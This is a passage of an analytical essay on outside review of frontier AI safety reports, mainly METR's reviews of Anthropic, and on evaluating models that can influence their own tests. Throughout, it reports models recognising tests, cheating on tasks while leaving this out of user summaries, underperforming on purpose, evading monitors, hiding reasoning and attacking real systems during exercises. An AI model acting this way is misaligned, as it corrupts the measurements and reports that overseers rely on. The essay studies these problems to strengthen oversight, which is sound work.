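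METR reviewed one section of the Risk Report and left out the two on chemical and biological weapons. It said it lacked the expertise to check whether AI research was a good indicator for those fields. It also didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence private. The review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic introduced in April, before the review came out.

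Anthropic could veto publication at that time, although its terms for METR's embedded team have since changed. It didn't use the veto or redact anything. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because if the review had never appeared, outsiders could have asked why.

METR began work on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March. On 8 May it published two versions of its review, one covering the Risk Report as it stood and the other covering the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. In the second version, METR dropped its complaints about the missing answer and the word "modest", and stated that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. Someone reading only that version could easily miss the miscount, which appears only in a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends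 the original version to readers. Publishing both versions lets a company correct its mistakes while keeping a record of them. METR had done the same in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the 11 February version of a report on Opus 4.6 and a second review covered the 3 March version.

### Questions that changed a report

METR's first review of this kind, in October 2025, shows how a reviewer can improve a report before publication. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and similar models would, on their own, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Part of their argument was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so monitors would probably notice if it attempted such actions.

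That argument is weaker if Anthropic's training discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions, because the model might have learned to conceal them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later disclosed more about the problem in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

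Nobody could have found this error by reading the report, and Anthropic itself seems not to have known about it. An outsider's question gave the staff a reason to check something they had taken for granted. This is probably the best example so far of a review uncovering a new fact instead of only criticising an argument.

METR still disagreed with part of the final version. It thought Opus 4 might be able to do simple harmful reasoning without writing it down, and might recognise a test more easily than Anthropic allowed for. It agreed that the overall risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. An earlier draft of the review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. So most of the reviewers' influence came before publication, and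 readers know about it only because METR gave the earlier totals.

METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were true. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses to the checklist, so that it could compare the two accounts. This is a good method because an employee who doesn't know the official answer can't simply repeat it. But METR interviewed only one person before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview could easily have missed some. It also couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer that was trying to game the review.

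OpenAI asked for advice on its gpt-oss tests at a more useful stage, while it could still change the experiments. In October 2025 METR published a summary of its recommendations and what OpenAI had done about them. Adding a "<1%" option to Anthropic's survey would have been easy before the 16 employees answered it, but METR reviewed the survey afterward and could only suggest the change for the next one.

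### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covered the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2 that its staff were using heavily. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

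Anthropic's change of rating from "very low" to "low" went against its own interest, so it deserves more weight than a reassurance would. The company could have defended the old rating, since it acknowledged that the evidence might still support "very low". But the change did the company little harm, because "low" is still reassuring and an unchanged rating would have looked odd after the incidents it had already disclosed. The change is good evidence that Anthropic became less confident between February and August, but much weaker evidence that "low" is the right rating.

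In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who rely only on a report can find gaps in its reasoning or unsupported claims, but they can't discover a company's factual mistakes about its own training, as METR did in 2025 by asking questions. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

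Anthropic could also veto SecureBio's pilot review of the chemical and biological section, so readers can't treat the published reviews as a fair sample unless they know how many the company commissioned.

### A second opinion on the research threshold

The August report also revisited automated research. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold since February. Anthropic now expected problems to start when AI doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI was speeding it up. The change addresses METR's complaint in May that research could become dangerously fast without full automation, though it isn't clear whether the complaint prompted it. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic said its models hadn't reached the threshold but was less confident about this than before.

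In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

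So in one report Anthropic raised its own risk rating in one section and, in METR's view, gave too mild a picture in another. A company that admits a problem in one place may not have been equally frank elsewhere. The two METR reviews also show how much reviewers depend on access to company information. With the internal report alone, the October reviewers would have had trouble establishing how fast Anthropic's research was moving, while the November reviewers had the company's data on it.

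### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR had collected that data for a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff interviewed Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal records on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

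The best single measurement came from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

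Anthropic's staff believed AI was helping them far more than this. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an available computer to run it.

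METR thus gave little weight to staff opinion both in May, when it was reassuring, and in November, when it was alarming. This consistency is a good sign in a reviewer, and there is some evidence for treating such opinions cautiously. In a METR (2026) survey on AI's effect on people's work, respondents' median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, which METR suspects is because they knew about earlier research in which people's impressions of AI's benefits didn't match the measured effect.

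The estimates are close enough to Anthropic's threshold that small decisions about method could settle whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic could reduce such disputes by registering in advance which models count, which years form the baseline, and what it will do if the margin of error includes the threshold. The last matters most because a margin as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 would let the company argue either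 way.

### More access for the reviewer, less evidence for the reader

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its conclusions. METR could publish those conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions, but it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would help competitors and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

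McCandlish's argument is stronger here than for most redactions, because the same information is both a trade secret and dangerous. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic made small redactions that METR considered justified. METR learned far more in the November study than in the pilot, but readers could check far less. This will probably keep happening as reviewers get deeper access, because the most sensitive material is often the most informative. A second outside group could help by examining the unredacted evidence and publishing its own conclusion. Readers still couldn't see the data, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of it.

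Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the following year, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer who had stopped after two weeks might have published one of those earlier views.

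### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings in 2025 and in both of its reviews of the automated-research sections. If a reviewer and a company reach the same conclusion from the same files, their agreement does not amount to two independent opinions, because anything missing from the files will mislead both of them.

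Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that if it is unsafe, the company's evidence fails to show the danger 60% of the time, perhaps because nobody ran the right test. If the model is safe, the evidence always looks clean. The reviewer endorses the company's conclusion 95% of the time when the evidence looks clean and 10% of the time when it shows a danger. An endorsement then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to 6.7%. If the reviewer never missed a danger shown in the evidence, an endorsement would still lower it only to about 6.3%. If the original reviewer instead gathered new evidence that cut the share of hidden dangers from 60% to 30%, an endorsement would lower it to 4%. In this example, finding new evidence helps much more than reading the company's evidence more carefully.

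A refusal to endorse the conclusion is far more informative than an endorsement. If the ordinary reviewer had only the company's evidence, a refusal would raise the risk from 10% to about 46%. The company chose the material and could make its best case, so a reviewer who still isn't convinced has probably found a real problem. METR's finding that the survey couldn't support a "very low" rating is therefore stronger evidence about the February report than METR's agreement with the rating is about the model.

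By this standard, METR's agreement in May 2026 is worth more than its agreement in 2025, because in May it relied heavily on its own tests and on the model's public record. The acceleration study falls in between. Almost all the data came from Anthropic, but METR could ask for more and interview the people who produced it. METR also found substantial acceleration, which thezvi notes the team hadn't expected. The finding isn't clearly against Anthropic's interest, though. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

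Who commissions the review also matters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so. If the trust commissioned the next review, it could let the reviewer decide which section to examine and which raw records to see. For a staff survey, the reviewer could ask for every original answer and follow-up message, then contact a few of the people who had given reassuring answers.

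## When the model under test can influence the result

The model under test can affect the result, as can the people who run, pay for and review the test. Unlike a drug in a trial, a capable AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it behaves in ordinary use. It may get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or a low one by performing below its ability. Testers often ask it why it did something, and its answer may be wrong. They also increasingly use the same model, or a closely related one, to build the test, grade the answers and summarise the results. None of this requires the model to have a hidden plan. Training that rewards high scores can produce habits that raise scores without the work the testers wanted to measure.

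### The car that recognised its emissions test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect a laboratory emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which accused the company in September 2015, said the software used signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

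Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory. A second laboratory, however honest, would have passed them too, so the researchers had to measure emissions under conditions that the software didn't treat as a test.

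Testing AI models is harder than testing car emissions. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could look for the people and documents responsible, but a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Cars are also easier to test in ordinary use, because every diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey. The worst harms from an AI model are rare, and testers can't let a model help with a real attack to find out whether it would.

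### Why a second evaluator may add almost nothing

In the running example, a safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose an unsafe model recognises tests with probability 0.5, always passes the ones it recognises, and still passes the others with probability 0.2. Its overall chance of passing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5. A pass then lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 6.9%, rather than to 2.4%.

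A second evaluator, with no ties to the developer or the first evaluator, now runs its own test, and the model passes again. If a model that recognises one test also recognises the other, an unsafe model passes both with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.52. A safe model passes both with probability 0.81, so the combined ratio is only about 1.56. The table shows how much stronger the evidence from two passes can be when the model can't recognise both tests, assuming all other errors are independent.

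| What an unsafe model recognises | Likelihood ratio of two passes | Risk that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests or neither, with equal probability | 1.56 | 6.7% |
| Each test half the time, independently | 2.25 | 4.7% |
| The first test half the time, the second never | 6.75 | 1.6% |
| Neither test | 20.25 | 0.5% |

In the first case, a third pass would reduce the ratio slightly, to about 1.45. A safe model sometimes fails by chance, but a model that recognises every test never does, so a longer perfect record is slightly more suspicious.

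Evaluators who are independent of each other can still make the same errors. Two groups with separate funding and staff may both use invented companies, tidy file names and messages written by another AI model, all of which can reveal that the scenario is a test. A second evaluator therefore adds most when it gives the model different kinds of material from the first, which might mean using real tasks instead of invented ones.

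### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They gave each model 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody would act on the answer or merely score it. They calculated roughly how often a model would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but Anthropic has since replaced it several times, so today's models can probably do better.

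Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. The ranking could change with a different mix of real conversations, because all the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

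A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six fairly small models whose internals anyone can inspect. A simple detector that read the models' internal activity could tell test prompts from real conversations in every model, scoring above 70% on the same measure. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the detector's readings barely predicted which answers would contain one. The detector's scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that worked best in each model, and it may partly have picked up differences in style between exam questions and chat. Even so, testers who count only a model's remarks about being tested will probably miss many cases where it recognises the test.

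Models' remarks about being tested are becoming more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which had access to a near-final version for three days. At the second-highest reasoning setting, mentions of being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Heidari and colleagues mention another outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model produced such remarks so often.

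Anthropic made a similar decision about its own tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025. It withheld the full results from simulated scenarios involving blackmail and other crimes, saying that the model had clearly recognised many of them as tests and that the results might not represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but Anthropic could have published them with the same warning. A registered plan could include a validity check for recognition, such as voiding a test if the model mentions being tested in more than 10% of transcripts. The company then couldn't cite recognition only when it disliked the result.

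### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested spoils the test only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested much more often than earlier models, but saw only modest effects on its behaviour.

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding tool. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had both models produce a new final step, while another model simulated the responses of the surrounding software. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model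 had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so its remarks about testing don't seem to explain the improvement. The replays were also fairly convincing. A model asked to pick the real transcript from each pair chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The monitor is the weak point because it relied on the models' reasoning to identify misbehaviour. In the same system card, OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The number of flags may therefore have dropped from 73 to 34 partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

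A model that recognises a test may also behave worse, because it concludes nothing real is at stake. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to have been left open by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the targets might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly works out that the targets are fake, the test result overstates the danger.

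Suspecting a test is a poor excuse for a model's harmful actions, though, because the model can be wrong. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In two of them, the model had written in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation. All four exercises came from the same outside partner, another example of how several tests can share one fault.

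Researchers who want to measure how a model's recognition of a test affects its behaviour should report both. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for willingness to sabotage safety research, and also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use and whether they tended to do so. A more direct method is to adjust the internal activity associated with recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the adjustment can damage the model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments made one of their models return empty answers.

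### When cheating spoils the measurement

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

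| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three ways of scoring a cheating attempt is satisfactory, and METR considered none of the resulting figures robust. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success gives credit for cheating instead of the skill being tested. Leaving it out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

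Pre-registration probably wouldn't have made this result reliable, because it can stop a tester from choosing the most convenient figure but can't recover what the cheating concealed. METR already had a standard rule, and if it had followed that rule and published only 11.3 hours, readers would have had a precise-looking figure that could be far too low. It was better to publish all three figures, as METR did.

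METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also rated the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. To its credit, METR disclosed that it had to rely on OpenAI's numbers when its own test broke down, so the two assessments aren't independent.

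Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot than cheating, because a low score looks the same whether the model can't do a task or is holding back. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in scenarios where a good score would have led to the removal of its abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to try to underperform undetected, it could evade a monitor designed to catch this. These findings show that testers can't assume a low score reflects a model's best effort. However, they come from contrived situations and don't show that models often hold back on real safety tests.

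METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's open cheating, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released ten weeks later, did misbehave much less. In a test that tempted models to attack a forbidden decoy, Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting and Astra never did.

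METR's reasoning holds because a clean record is likely both if the model has improved and if it has become better at hiding misbehaviour, so the record alone can't do much to show which happened. Readers also need to know what changed in training. If OpenAI had penalised misbehaviour only when its monitor noticed it, the clean record would be much weaker evidence of improvement than if OpenAI had removed the tasks that rewarded cheating.

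### What a model says about itself

A model's statement that it is safe, or that its developer acts responsibly, is almost worthless as evidence. The developer trained the model and could have trained it to say something else. Most safe models and most unsafe ones would call themselves safe, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. A model's criticism of its developer deserves no special trust either, since it may just repeat what critics have published. Such statements are useful mainly when they point to something a person can check.

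In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

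The worst of the three incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the system was real after only about one in 100 of its actions. The investigators also interrupted the transcript at many points and asked whether the model might be causing real harm. It admitted the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% when told that the question was a private note. Both sets of answers are weak evidence because they changed with the stated audience.

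The wording of a question also mattered. When investigators asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, whether it had permission to access the company it was attacking, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

Anthropic learned more by changing the transcript and observing what Mythos 5 did next, which let investigators check the model's explanation against its behaviour. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to say that they might be, but didn't clearly reduce its harmful actions. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

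A model's visible reasoning is usually more informative than its final answer. The news site Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often called its behavior cheating in its reasoning but left it out of its summaries for users. But the reasoning is incomplete, and it may be getting less useful. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than Sol could, and could do much more without writing any reasoning. Reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In one OpenAI experiment, a model's reasoning about how it would be graded became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. A plan to cheat in a model's reasoning is therefore strong evidence, but reasoning without one is only mildly reassuring.

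### AI models as graders and analysts

Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so developers and evaluators use AI models to grade them. The reasoning of the model under test can mislead these graders. When Anthropic ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, however, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Evaluators should therefore run a grader both with and without the reasoning, and look closely at cases where the two results differ.

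Graders may also favour models like themselves. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models scored a transcript higher when told that Claude had written it. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, but the effect for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The small effects are encouraging, but the test only measured bias towards the name. A grader trained on similar data might still accept the same weak excuses as the model it is grading.

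The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of evaluators relying on AI analysts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol analyze this material, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

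The investigators reported several mistakes that took them some time to notice. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators warned that their anecdotes might therefore describe deception too charitably, or make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

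Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst also created an unusual conflict of interest, because it made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company could have provided a useful check, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. The transcripts weren't entirely trustworthy either, because about 7% contained actions that the agents had disguised, although all the examples the investigators found were small experiments.

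Some of the findings are more secure than others. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and added a much broader set after the investigators pointed out the gaps. To check the final collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Anyone with access could repeat that check, but the account of why the agents acted as they did depends much more on the AI analysts' judgment. METR doubts that it could have done the work in the time available without those analysts, so the realistic alternative was a much narrower investigation.

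Anthropic's search for similar incidents had a different fault. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on AI agents to find those in which Claude might have reached the internet, but the agents missed a group of them. Outside scrutiny helped expose the gap even before METR began its work, because staff noticed it in August while collecting records for METR. Those records contained the fourth incident, from January 2026.

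Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs such as web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is a useful but weak check, because a search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would do so about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. It could better estimate how often the search catches incidents by having someone outside the search team hide a few dozen realistic examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

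### Evidence that depends less on the model

No real source of evidence is completely independent of the model, but several give it less opportunity to affect the result.

Deployment records show what a model does when people use it for real work. Cautious use inside the company can supply some of these records before a public launch, and replays like OpenAI's can extend them. They provide little evidence about very rare harms, and OpenAI warned that its employees' coding tasks differ from what the public does. Incidents are similarly informative because nobody designed them. Anthropic admitted that its testing before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. But some incidents go unnoticed, so a short list may reflect poor monitoring.

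METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* combines the questions of what incidents have occurred inside a company and whether its training may be suppressing signs of something worse. According to The Decoder, METR also wants outside investigators to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour, and suggests retraining a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

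Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 shows why training records are valuable. The company trained two versions, one with a few early exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible. The versions' alignment test results differed only slightly, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises, partly because staff found it much more usable. It later trained a comparison version with a wider range of such exercises. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a 10-point scale where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A reviewer with the training records could have asked about it before release, when the test scores gave little reason for concern.

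Studying a model's internals could eventually show whether it has recognised a test or is misreporting what it knows, but for now this provides supporting evidence at best. Anthropic's tools weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. However, one of the tools can produce false explanations, and the company's researchers still trust the model's visible reasoning more than these tools.

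For some dangers, testers can instead measure what people are able to do with the model's help. They could randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, then count how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. The result doesn't depend on the model's own report of how helpful it was or on an AI grader's rating of its advice. The model could still recognise the trial and give poor help, so testers should use a version trained to comply and read a sample of the conversations.

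## What release rules require of outside evidence

An outside test can stop a dangerous release only if somebody has the power to act on the result. In the United States, that is almost always the developer, because no federal agency has a specific legal power to block a model that fails a safety test. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the most capable models, have independent experts test them, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. But the Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and companies don't need its approval before a release.

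The table compares what the main laws and voluntary policies require a developer to do with outside evidence.

| Rule | Must the developer obtain it? | Must the developer disclose it? | Must the developer act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** (optional to sign) | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, to the EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | It must consider it when judging whether the risk is acceptable |
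| **California's SB 53** | No | It must say how far outsiders were involved | No |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | No | Much as in California | No |
| **White House Accord** (voluntary) | Yes, on whether the company's controls work | To a committee of the company's board | The committee should see that problems are fixed |
| **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** (voluntary) | Its Risk Reports are subject to outside review | METR's reviews are public, though Anthropic could have vetoed several | No |
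| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** (voluntary) | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | System cards usually summarise it | No |
| **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** (voluntary) | No | No | No |

### The European code and the state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most capable models.

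A company can skip the outside tests if the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is more worrying because the company relies largely on its own tests to show that two models are similar. If weak elicitation in those tests hides a new ability, the company is also exempt from the outside test that might have found it. The second exception would be easy to abuse if a company could offer evaluators poor terms and then report that nobody had applied.

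The Code also says that outside evaluators should have appropriate access, information and time, but the company decides first what is appropriate. It is unclear whether SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra would qualify. The AI Office can disagree with the company, but it normally receives the company's report on a model at about the time of release, which leaves little time to ask for a longer test.

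California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. In the summary, developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they could comply by reporting that none were. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework. It can therefore enforce a promise of outside testing made in the framework, which gives cautious companies a reason not to make one.

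New York came closer to regulating releases. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Anthropic supported both laws, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes them as transparency measures suited to a time when the risks were less clear. Transparency helps outsiders notice when a company has used no independent evaluators, but neither state can delay a release for that reason.

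### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

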